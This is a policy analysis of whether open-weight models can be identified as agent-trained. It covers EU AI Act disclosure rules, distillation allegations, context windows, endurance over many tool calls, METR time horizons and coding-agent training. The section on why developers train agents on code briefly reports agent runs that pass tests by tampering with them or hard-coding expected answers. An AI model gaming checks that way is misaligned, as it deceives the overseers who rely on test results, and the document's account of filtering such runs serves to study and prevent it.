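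The Act waives both sets of documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. The provider must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The waiver does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category that depends largely on training compute.

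These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before the duties began, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. As of late 2026, the developer of a new open-source model below the systemic-risk level must publish a list of data sources but doesn't have to document its training methods for anyone.

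The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers may not close this gap in disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that its signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies.

### Incentives to exaggerate and to stay silent

Developers currently have reasons to advertise agent training. Moonshot AI gave the Kimi K2 report the subtitle "Open Agentic Intelligence", and the title of Arcee AI's announcement calls its model an "Open Reasoning Model for Agents". The announcement also says the model came second on PinchBench, a test of agent work, and costs about 96% less than the leader. Wan and colleagues observe that companies benefit commercially from publishing capability results, and 12 of their 13 companies did so. A developer that used only a small amount of tool-use data could truthfully call its model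 "agentic" and let customers assume it had more agent training than it did.

A rule that restricted agent-trained models would reverse developers' incentive to disclose agent training. K2-Horizon would be the easiest model to classify because its developers published the most, while a company that released only weights and a short model card might avoid the restriction. Developers might also describe the same work differently, for example by calling agent trajectories "synthetic coding data".

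A restriction would also change how strong a disclosure is as evidence. A claim of agent training is weak evidence now because it helps sell the model, but under a restriction it would be strong evidence because it would go against the developer's interests. Silence would become even less informative than it is now. Error rates measured on models from 2023 to 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to how well this marker would work once a law relied on it.

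A regulator could respond by presuming that any undocumented model is agent-trained. This would remove the incentive to withhold documentation, but it would also cover thousands of hobbyists' derivatives whose makers have nothing to disclose. Penalties for false statements would deter established companies more than anonymous uploaders.

### Learning from another company's agent

A developer can also give a model agent skills by training it on the output of someone else's agent. This is *distillation* in the broad sense of training one model on text that another generated. The new model may never have acted in an environment, and the developer may not mention where the text came from.

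In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Targets included |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in reinforcement learning |
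| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a larger allegation in a letter to US senators, accusing Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian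 Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back.

The US government made a similar accusation about Kimi K3 in July. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). After several US agencies issued a joint advisory in September, the ministry again called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

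Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the companies it accused and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. It attributed the campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. This evidence about access to Claude could establish who sent the requests, but it doesn't show how much of the output went into a particular released model. An outsider who has only the weights cannot repeat the investigation, because the account records belong to Anthropic.

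The allegations do little to change whether these models count as agents, since Moonshot AI and MiniMax openly describe their own agent training. A chat model would be harder to classify if its developer had fine-tuned it on Claude's tool calls without saying so. Even the most open developers are limited in what they can disclose when they train on another model's outputs. The K2-Horizon team named Kimi K3 as a source of its trajectories, but it cannot publish what Moonshot AI used to train K3.

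### Inferring agent training from the model itself

Research on *model provenance*, or where a model came from, can partly help, and is most successful at finding a model's parent, the model it was derived from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, 2025) compares the outputs of two models and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. In a test on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the models it flagged as derivatives were correctly identified, and it found 80–90% of all the derivatives. If the parent is known to be agent-trained, such a test could expose an undeclared derivative. It would not show what a developer added to a chat model's weights, and the models tested were far smaller than Kimi K3.

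Identifying a teacher is harder, because the student shares none of the teacher's weights. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Somin Wadhwa and colleagues found that shared phrases did not reliably identify a student's teacher, but that students tended to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns. The researchers tested tasks such as summarising and answering questions, so the result may not carry over to agent runs, which consist largely of commands and code. They also chose each teacher from a known list of candidates. Cruder clues, such as a model calling itself Claude, disappear when developers filter their data, as the K2-Horizon team did. These clues can also mislead, because a model can pick up such statements from ordinary web pages.

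A third method, *membership inference*, is used to test whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unexpectedly well. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several versions on pre-training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) and found that most barely did better than guessing. Fine-tuning data may be easier to detect, because developers often train on it more than once, but the inspector would still need copies of the suspected trajectories.

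An inspector might learn more from a model's behaviour than from any of these. To look for harness-specific habits, like those K2-Horizon's largest model learned in its final fine-tuning, the inspector could run a model in a popular harness and in an unfamiliar one that offers the same tools. A large gap in performance would suggest training on the popular harness, but a small gap would not rule out agent training, since a model can be trained in several harnesses, as Moonshot AI deliberately did with K3.

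Such a test would need calibration on models with known histories. K2-Horizon's checkpoints are well suited to this because a researcher could run the test on weights from before and after each training stage and check how often it was right. But the *K2-Horizon* team introduced agent trajectories as soon as it began lengthening the context window in mid-training, so only the earlier checkpoints could serve as examples of models without agent training. Those are raw pre-trained models with no chat training either, so the test might distinguish finished models from unfinished ones but not agent models from chat models.

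## Context length and endurance over many tool calls

Nearly every model card lists the context window size, so an inspector can check it even when the developer has published nothing about training. A large window seems like a plausible marker of agent training because tool results fill the window quickly, which gives developers who expect long runs a reason to offer more space.

The advertised context window is the maximum amount of text a model can accept. It can be much longer than the *effective context*, the length over which the model reliably uses the information in its prompt. Neither measures *endurance*, the ability to keep pursuing one task coherently over many successive tool calls. A model could accept a million tokens, begin to lose details after 100,000 and start repeating itself after forty tool calls.

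### How developers extend a window

Most open-weight models represent the order of tokens with *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE). The network compares tokens by means of lists of numbers. RoPE takes these numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position m, pair i turns by

m × b^(−2i/d),

where d is how many numbers RoPE rotates and b is a constant called the base. The comparison between two tokens depends on the difference between their angles, and so on how far apart they are. The first pairs turn quickly and the last ones very slowly.

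On text much longer than the training examples, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. *K2-Horizon* reports pre-training on sequences of 8,192 tokens with a base of 500,000. In the 32-billion-parameter model, where d is 128, the slowest pair turns by about 1° over that length, but it would turn by about 74° over 512k tokens (524,288). The team therefore raised the base to 10 million, which reduces the turn over 512k tokens to about 4°.

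It then trained the model on longer text, first at 32k tokens, then 128k and 512k. This takes little compute compared with pre-training. The largest model trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens at the 512k length, 2% of the 15.1 trillion in its pre-training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on a successor to Kimi K2, describes a similar progression from sequences of 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and then 262,144.

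Another method, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2023, divides every position by a constant. With a divisor of 4, token 131,072 gets the angles that the model learned for token 32,768. A refinement called YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, because they distinguish neighbouring words, and rescales the slow ones.

Some extensions need only a configuration change, because the software calculates the angles while the model runs, using a base and a divisor that are settings rather than trained weights. In its Qwen2.5 model cards, Alibaba tells users to add a few lines to the configuration file to raise the window from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, and warns that this may hurt performance on short texts. Further training usually makes an extension work better, but the software doesn't check for it. The window in a configuration file is therefore about as easy to edit as a chat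 template.

### Why the window fails as a marker

A cutoff of 200,000 tokens would misclassify models in both directions:

| | Mainly a chat model | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Window above 200,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-1M (1 million), Llama 4 Scout (10 million) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1 million), Kimi K3 (1 million) |
| Window below 200,000 tokens | Llama 2 Chat (4,096) | Kimi K2 at release (128,000) |

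Alibaba released the two Qwen2.5-1M models in January 2025 for work with long documents. It trained them on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, then extended their context to a million tokens without further training by regrouping token positions. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model to generalise to a window about forty times longer. All three models can write tool calls, so classing them as chat models is a judgment about their main purpose. Neither developer presented the long window as evidence of skill at agent work.

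Kimi K2 had a window of 128,000 tokens when Moonshot AI released it in July 2025, yet it solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The September version doubled the window to 256,000 tokens and solved 69.2%. The cutoff would therefore have reclassified K2 as an agent after an update that made it only slightly better at repairing software. A cutoff of 100,000 tokens would have included the July version, but also Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from 2024 with a window of 128,000.

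Models with the same context window can differ greatly as agents. Five of the six K2-Horizon models have a 512k-token window, but their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 range from 39.7% for the 3.7-billion-parameter model to 70.2% for the largest, though the test settings for the smaller models may not have been identical. The sixth model has a 128k window because the team wanted it to fit in a phone's memory, a reason unrelated to whether it was meant to be an agent.

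The September version of K2 and its successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, both have a window of 256,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, the earlier version scored 7.4% and K2 Thinking scored 60.2%, according to Moonshot AI's model card for K2 Thinking, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified were nearly level, at 69.2% and 71.3%. The difference on BrowseComp isn't due to a larger window, but it cannot be attributed to endurance alone, because K2 Thinking reasons between tool calls and the earlier version doesn't.

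### How much of the window a model can use

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested whether models could apply one simple operation to every record in a long document. The tasks included adding numbers, sorting lists of identifiers, looking up variables and rearranging tables. About half of each test's length was input and half was the required output. Averaged over seven open-weight models, accuracy fell by 62.8% as the total length rose from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

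DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best at every length, but its share of correct records fell from 90.9% to 55.4% as documents grew to only about an eighth of its context window. It completed 41 of the 240 longest documents without an error. The kind of task mattered as much as the length. At 128,000 tokens, the model got 96.1% of the arithmetic right but only 26.2% of the table work.

The errors suggest that the models understood the task but lost their place. In the sorting test, they often wrote a correctly sorted list that didn't match the list in the input. Removing the record numbers made this worse, because the models then had to track their position from the surrounding text.

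These results probably understate what an agent could do with the same documents, because Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the models no tools. An agent with a Python interpreter could sort thousands of records with a short script and check the output. The test measures one part of endurance, and a harness can partly compensate for a model that lacks it.

Finding a passage is easier than transforming a whole document, but it also becomes less reliable with length. *DeepSeek-V4* includes a test in which the model must pick out one of eight similar items from a long conversation. V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and 0.59 at a million. An inspector comparing models by effective context would therefore have to specify the task and the acceptable error rate, and different choices could change their ranking.

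Long windows also take a lot of memory and computation. A server stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time it generates a new token. For a long agent run, this store can fill the memory of the server's chips. V4-Pro merges the entries for neighbouring tokens, in groups of 4 in some layers and 128 in others. At a million tokens, it needs 10% of the memory that V3.2 would need for this store and 27% of the computation per new token. Such a design is somewhat better evidence than a long window alone that a model was prepared for agent work, but it also helps people who analyse long documents.

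### Runs that are longer than the window

When the prompt outgrows the context window, a harness can keep the run going by shortening the history, as Codex does. In Moonshot AI's tests of K2 Thinking, the harness hid all previous tool outputs once the prompt passed 256,000 tokens. This removed the retrieved pages from the prompt but kept the model's reasoning and the record of its tool calls.

Moonshot AI allowed K2 Thinking up to 300 steps on search tasks, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning at each step. A run that used the whole allowance would produce 7.2 million tokens of reasoning, about 28 times the model's context window. An average of 850 tokens per step, including tool results, would fill the window in 300 steps. Most web pages are longer than that, so a long search depends on the harness's rule for discarding text as well as on the model.

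On BrowseComp, the K2-Horizon team's harness discarded the whole history of tool calls whenever the prompt reached 95,000 tokens, a method DeepSeek had proposed for V3.2. The largest model scored 72.8% while using less than a fifth of its 512k-token window. A regulatory cap on context windows would therefore do little to prevent long runs, at least in web search, where an agent can start again from the question and a few findings. A cap might matter more in programming tasks that require many files in view at once, though the agent can reread files when it needs them.

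### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose that an agent performs each step correctly with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing n steps is then

P = p^n.

Small differences in reliability become very large over a long run:

| Reliability per step | 50 steps completed | 300 steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 5% |
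| 99.9% | 95% | 74% |

An agent needs a per-step reliability of about 99.77% to have an even chance of completing 300 steps. This helps explain why endurance seemed to appear suddenly. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% looks almost unchanged on a single tool call, and a test of single calls would need thousands of examples to measure the difference well.

The formula gives too low a success rate for agents that can recover from errors. If a command fails, the agent can usually read the error message and try another. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%, though the repairs take a few extra steps. Training an agent to notice and repair its mistakes can therefore help as much as cutting its error rate by 90%.

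Errors also depend on one another. An agent that misunderstands the task at step 5 may carry out the next 200 steps flawlessly and still fail. An error can make later errors more likely, because the model continues from a prompt that contains it. When the K2-Horizon team tested its largest model after mid-training, the model repeated whole blocks of reasoning word for word in 57 attempts, in one case 76 times in a row.

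*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, provides evidence against a single failure rate. It describes how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all six times on only about one task in 64. Its results evidently depended much more on the task than on bad luck at some step along the way.

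### Claims of hundreds of tool calls

Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*) with the best-known claim about endurance. According to the model card, K2 Thinking behaves coherently over 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls, while earlier models degrade after 30 to 50. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considered it one of the first open-weight models able to make several hundred calls in a row, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

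The model card doesn't define "degrade" or give success rates for runs of different lengths. The claimed range also tops out at 300 steps, the limit on search tasks, so those tests couldn't show whether the model could go further. The limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, was 120 steps. The high BrowseComp score suggests that many of the long searches were productive, but it doesn't show how many steps the successful ones took.

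Other companies' pages repeat the claim without testing it, so an inspector who found it on several sites would still have only one source. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) has the same wording as FriendliAI's copy of the card, but lists a Terminal-Bench score of 36.8% where FriendliAI has 47.1%.

Moonshot AI wrote that the chat mode on its website gave K2 Thinking fewer tools and steps, so users there might not reproduce the benchmark scores. On the website, the model would therefore look more like a chatbot with a few tools than the long-running agent seen in the test harness, even though the weights are the same.

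The next version made consecutive calls a less useful measure. Kimi K2.5 can act as an *orchestrator*, which divides a task among several *subagents* that work at the same time. Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator in this arrangement and kept the subagents' weights fixed, because otherwise it would have been hard to tell which of them deserved credit for a result. To measure the length of such a run, the company counts *critical steps*:

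critical steps = Σ_t (main_t + max_i sub_{t,i}),

where main_t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t and sub_{t,i} is the number taken by subagent i. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start ten subagents, nine of which need 20 steps each and one of which needs 30. The run has 211 steps in total but only 31 critical ones.

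On broad searches, this arrangement cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 and raised a score that combines accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. A rule that restricted models able to make 200 consecutive calls might miss a system that did the same work in parallel runs of 30 calls each.

Counting the total number of calls instead would create a different problem, because a model can make a very large number of calls that achieve nothing unless its training corrects for this. Moonshot AI rewarded the orchestrator for starting subagents, since it might otherwise have learned to do everything alone. But that reward also encouraged it to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the company added a reward for subtasks that the subagents finished. It reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training.

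Claims about endurance in 2026 have shifted towards hours of work and finished products. Moonshot AI described a 13-hour run in which Kimi K2.6 optimised an existing codebase, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often such runs fail. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes K3 as built to research the web across hundreds of queries and carry a task through to a finished file. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running programming work. This result is better evidence than a count of tool calls because the test scores the outcome.

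### Longer runs can be a sign of failure

K2-Horizon's largest model needed fewer turns as it became more capable. Between the end of mid-training and the final release, its average on Terminal-Bench fell from 43.6 turns per attempt to 24.9, while its success rate nearly doubled. Two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, had higher success rates and averaged 11.4 turns. Among these models, longer runs did not indicate greater capability.

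Some of the early turns were wasted on *interrupt loops*, which the team defined as five or more consecutive turns in which an agent tried to interrupt or close a program. Reinforcement learning and merging barely reduced these loops, from 12.9% of attempts to 11.6%, but the final fine-tuning almost eliminated them.

Reinforcement learning changed the form of the loops. Before it, 61.8% of consecutive turns inside a loop repeated exactly the same commands, compared with 0.3% afterwards. A simple check for repeated commands would have found most of the early loops and almost none of the later ones. The loops lengthened the runs in which they occurred, but *K2-Horizon* doesn't calculate how much of the fall in average turns came from removing them. The released model also spent 11.7% of its turns checking its work, down from 17.4%.

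The K2-Horizon team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to loops, so it added a short final stage that used examples of the models' own looping output to discourage looping. A small model that makes 300 calls may therefore be stuck in a loop, and an inspector would have to read the trajectory or check the result to find out.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people, instead of counting tool calls. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR stresses that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks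 they complete.

The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. If h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, METR (2026) calculates the horizon for a success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For p = 0.8, the expression in brackets is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would therefore have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A rule based on time horizons would have to specify the success rate, because that choice could easily change the permitted task length by a factor of four.

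METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Many broad web searches would not count as long either, even if an agent made hundreds of calls. Debugging a complex program would, because each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried before. This definition comes closer than a count of calls to the ability that a tool-only rule is meant to cover.

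Few independent measurements of open-weight models exist. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and K2 Thinking in November. Its log lists no further open-weight models through May 2026. In a preliminary evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as the leading models of late 2024. This lag of roughly half a year is more informative than a comparison of context windows.

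The time-horizon scale is uneven, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would separate models that differ very little in ability.

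In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A long time horizon on automatically scored programming tasks may therefore overstate how well a model would pursue a vaguer goal.

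Measuring a time horizon also takes much more work than reading a model card. METR has to find a reliable server for an open-weight model, choose and adjust a harness, complete about 1,000 runs and check them for cheating, which typically takes at least one or two weeks. A regulator could probably do this for the leading releases each year, but could not do it for the thousands of derivatives. A derivative's configuration file usually still lists the parent model's context window, even if fine-tuning has changed the model's endurance.

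## Coding-agent variants

Developers market some models specifically for programming, and checking that label is much faster than measuring a time horizon. But three kinds of model write code, and only one works as an agent. A *code-completion model* fills in text at a programmer's cursor. A chat model writes code on request and leaves the user to run and repair it. A *coding-agent model* has been trained to work inside a software project, where it opens files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

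| | Code completion | Chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The code before and after the cursor | A question | A bug report or request, with access to the project |
| Output | The missing text | An answer that contains code | Changed files |
| Typical training data | Source files with a piece moved | Questions with good answers | Records of agent runs, and tasks with tests |
| Surrounding program | An editor that inserts the text | A chat window | A harness with a shell and a file editor |
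| Examples | StarCoder, Codestral | Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | Devstral, Qwen3-Coder, KAT-Coder |

### From filling gaps to repairing projects

Language models normally predict text from left to right, but a programmer in the middle of a file needs code that also fits what comes next. Completion models learn this through *fill-in-the-middle* training. As *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023) explains, the training software cuts a file at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, and moves the middle to the end, with a marker in front of each piece. The model still predicts one token at a time, so it learns

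P(prefix) × P(suffix | prefix) × P(middle | prefix, suffix).

In use, the editor supplies the prefix and suffix, and the model writes the middle.

*StarCoder* (2023) describes an early open model family that can fill in missing code. A bug in the training of its successor showed how much this ability depends on dedicated training data. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, got fewer rearranged files than intended for most of its training. It filled in 48.4% of missing Python lines exactly, compared with 61.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

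Silicon Republic reported that the French company Mistral AI released the weights of its own completion model, Codestral, trained on more than 80 programming languages. Mistral AI optimised it for frequent requests that need a fast answer because a programmer is waiting. Completion has remained a separate product, and Google Cloud's *Codestral 2* describes the October 2025 version as built for fill-in-the-middle work.

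Alibaba also used fill-in-the-middle training for Qwen2.5-Coder, and the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) compares it with other models on five completion benchmarks. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared the family's base and chat versions at four sizes. Its results indicate that chat training can make a model worse at filling gaps in code. The chat versions did worse in ten of twelve comparisons on that task, although they did better in all eight on writing code from left to right.

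Coding agents needed different training data. *Devstral* (2025), by Mistral AI and All Hands AI, describes a 24-billion-parameter coding agent based on the general model Mistral Small 3. The team ran an agent on software tasks in the OpenHands harness and checked its final changes with unit tests. They fine-tuned the model on the better runs in two stages, then applied reinforcement learning to new runs. Devstral solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified with up to three attempts per problem. It solved only 36.8% with a limit of 30 turns instead of 50, while raising the limit to 100 made no difference. A completion model has no turn limit because it produces one piece of text and stops.

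Alibaba's later coding models took the same approach on a larger scale. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Its training included recorded runs from six harnesses. The team found that training in one harness transferred only weakly to others, so some of what a coding agent learns is specific to the harness it trained in.

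### How Kuaishou built KAT-Coder-V2

Kuaishou's KAT-Coder-V2 is the model that combined five specialists through on-policy distillation. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* gives an unusually full account of what each specialist practised:

| Specialist | Training material |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Over 2 million samples from accepted code changes and the issues behind them, 30,000 tasks with tests, and recorded runs of an agent answering questions about a codebase |
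| Web development | Web pages, each with three prompts ranging from about 50 words to more than 1,000 |
| Terminal | Expert-written tasks in 12 fields, including security and computational biology, and over 100,000 converted coding tasks |
| Web search | Over 100,000 questions that require search |
| General | Following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming contests |

Kuaishou's infrastructure can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. It intercepts the requests that a harness sends to a model, so engineers can plug in a product such as Claude Code without changing the product's code. The reinforcement learning data contained more than 100,000 samples. Kuaishou removed tasks that a leading closed model solved easily, and rewrote task descriptions in styles ranging from expert specifications to vague requests, because real users often leave out details.

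During distillation, Kuaishou also rewarded the combined model for completing its tasks. KAT-Coder-V2 would therefore count as agent-trained even under a narrow rule that required outcome-based rewards.

The technical report calls this combination "lossless" in its introduction but later mentions a slight loss compared with the separate specialists, without giving their scores. Xiaomi published scores for both the specialists and the combined model for MiMo-V2-Flash, a general model it built in a similar way. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), distillation raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.8 to 73.4, just below the specialist's 74.2. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, the student scored 45.4, compared with 51.7 for its best teacher.

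KAT-Coder-V2 solved 79.6% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, compared with the 80.8% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Kuaishou ran both models itself in two other harnesses, OpenCode, where KAT-Coder-V2 scored 74.8% and Opus 75.0%, and OpenClaw, where they scored 72.8% and 75.7%. The gap was larger on Claw-Eval, a test of general agent work, where KAT-Coder-V2 scored 55.6 and Opus 66.3 on the measure that requires success in all three runs.

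The best-known figures for Kuaishou's KAT-Coder line are for KAT-Coder-V2, a hosted model that people cannot download. The first version was also hosted, and *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes training it partly on runs from commercial coding harnesses. The company's Kwaipilot team has released the weights of related models, described in its *KAT-Dev*, *KAT-Dev-72B-Exp* and *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev*.

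| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| KAT-Dev, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Downloadable | 62.4% |
| KAT-Dev-72B-Exp (2025) | Downloadable | 74.6%, in SWE-agent |
| KAT-Coder (2025) | Hosted only | 73.4%, in Claude Code |
| KAT-Coder-V2 (2026) | Hosted only | 79.6%, in Claude Code |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, 35 billion parameters (2026) | Downloadable | 69.4%, in Claude Code |

### Why developers train agents on code

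Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and software projects often have tests that can provide one. When programmers fix a bug, they commonly add a test that fails without the fix. A model developer can give the agent the project as it stood before the fix, then run the tests on the agent's version. Kuaishou kept a task only if the known fix made all the failing tests pass without breaking any that had passed before. Nobody has to read the agent's code to score these tasks, whereas Kuaishou needed a panel of professional designers to judge its model's web pages.

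Alibaba produced about 800,000 tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next by inserting bugs into working projects, in addition to the tasks it took from real code changes on GitHub.

Automatic scores can still be wrong. Kuaishou audited early training runs and found that about 16% of trajectories contained at least one sandbox failure (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Some of these failures caused correct solutions to be marked wrong. Repairs reduced the rate of faulty feedback to below 2%. Kuaishou also filters out runs that pass the tests by tampering with them or hard-coding the expected answers.

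Developers who want a general agent also have good reason to train it on code, because this can teach it to use a terminal. Typed commands can install programs, query databases, download web pages and manage servers, so an agent that can use a terminal can operate much other software. Xiaomi's harness for code training had only three tools, which ran shell commands, replaced text and ended the task. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning in about 120,000 code environments also improved the model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

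### "Coding agent" as a marker

A developer that presents a model as a coding agent has probably trained it on agent runs. This holds for Devstral, Qwen3-Coder-Next and the KAT models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two smaller examples. Skywork-SWE was trained on checked OpenHands runs, and DeepSWE was trained with reinforcement learning alone. The coding-agent label should produce few false positives if the inspector first removes completion models.

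Separating coding agents from other code models takes some reading. A search for "coder" in model names would wrongly include Qwen2.5-Coder and miss Devstral. Excluding every model that supports fill-in-the-middle would also remove Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is a coding agent.

False negatives, meaning agent-trained models that aren't labelled as coding models, are a much bigger problem. In Alibaba's tests on SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent harness, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 70.6% of the problems, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 73.2% for Kimi K2.5 and 74.2% for GLM-4.7. None of these other leading open-weight models comes from a separate coding line. All three are several times larger than Qwen3-Coder-Next, so specialisation seems to have improved efficiency more than it added a kind of ability that general models lack.

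Kwaipilot's comparison of smaller models is stronger evidence against the marker. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an older coding model, solved 31.8% of the same benchmark, while the general model Qwen3.5-27B solved 68.6%. An inspector who went by the label would restrict the weaker agent and exempt the stronger one. Kwaipilot ran each model only once, and its score for another general model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was about 10 points below Alibaba's own. Using Alibaba's score would make the general models look even stronger.

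General models do well on coding-agent tasks because they now get the same training as the coding variants. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes how Alibaba trained the general model Qwen3-30B-A3B on software tasks with pass/fail scripts. The model's score on a multilingual repair benchmark rose from about 32% to 42%. Alibaba then applied the method to its flagship general model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Mistral AI is the clearest case of a developer merging its coding agent into a general model in 2026. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) presents one model that takes over the roles of a reasoning model, an image model and the coding agent Devstral. Codestral is not among the models it combines. DeepSeek had already merged its coding and chat lines in 2024, and its V4 models are general-purpose. Alibaba and Kuaishou still released separate coding models in 2026, and Moonshot AI offered kimi-k2.7-code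 before the general K3.

Even where developers keep separate coding and general lines, the descriptions of the models overlap. The title of Alibaba's announcement of the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, cited in *AgentOmnia* (2026), includes the phrase "Agentic coding power, now open to all". *Pairing Matters* (2026) lists GLM-4.7-Flash among the three "coding-specialized" models in its study of harnesses, but describes it only by its size, architecture and support for reasoning. Careful inspectors could easily disagree about which models carry the marker. A developer facing a restriction on coding agents could also follow Mistral AI's example and include the same abilities in a general model.

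### Whether a coding agent is a narrow tool

A rule that permits only tools would readily allow a completion model, which displays a suggestion for the programmer to accept or reject, much as Google Maps proposes a route in Karnofsky's example. But a coding agent carries out many actions before anyone sees the result.

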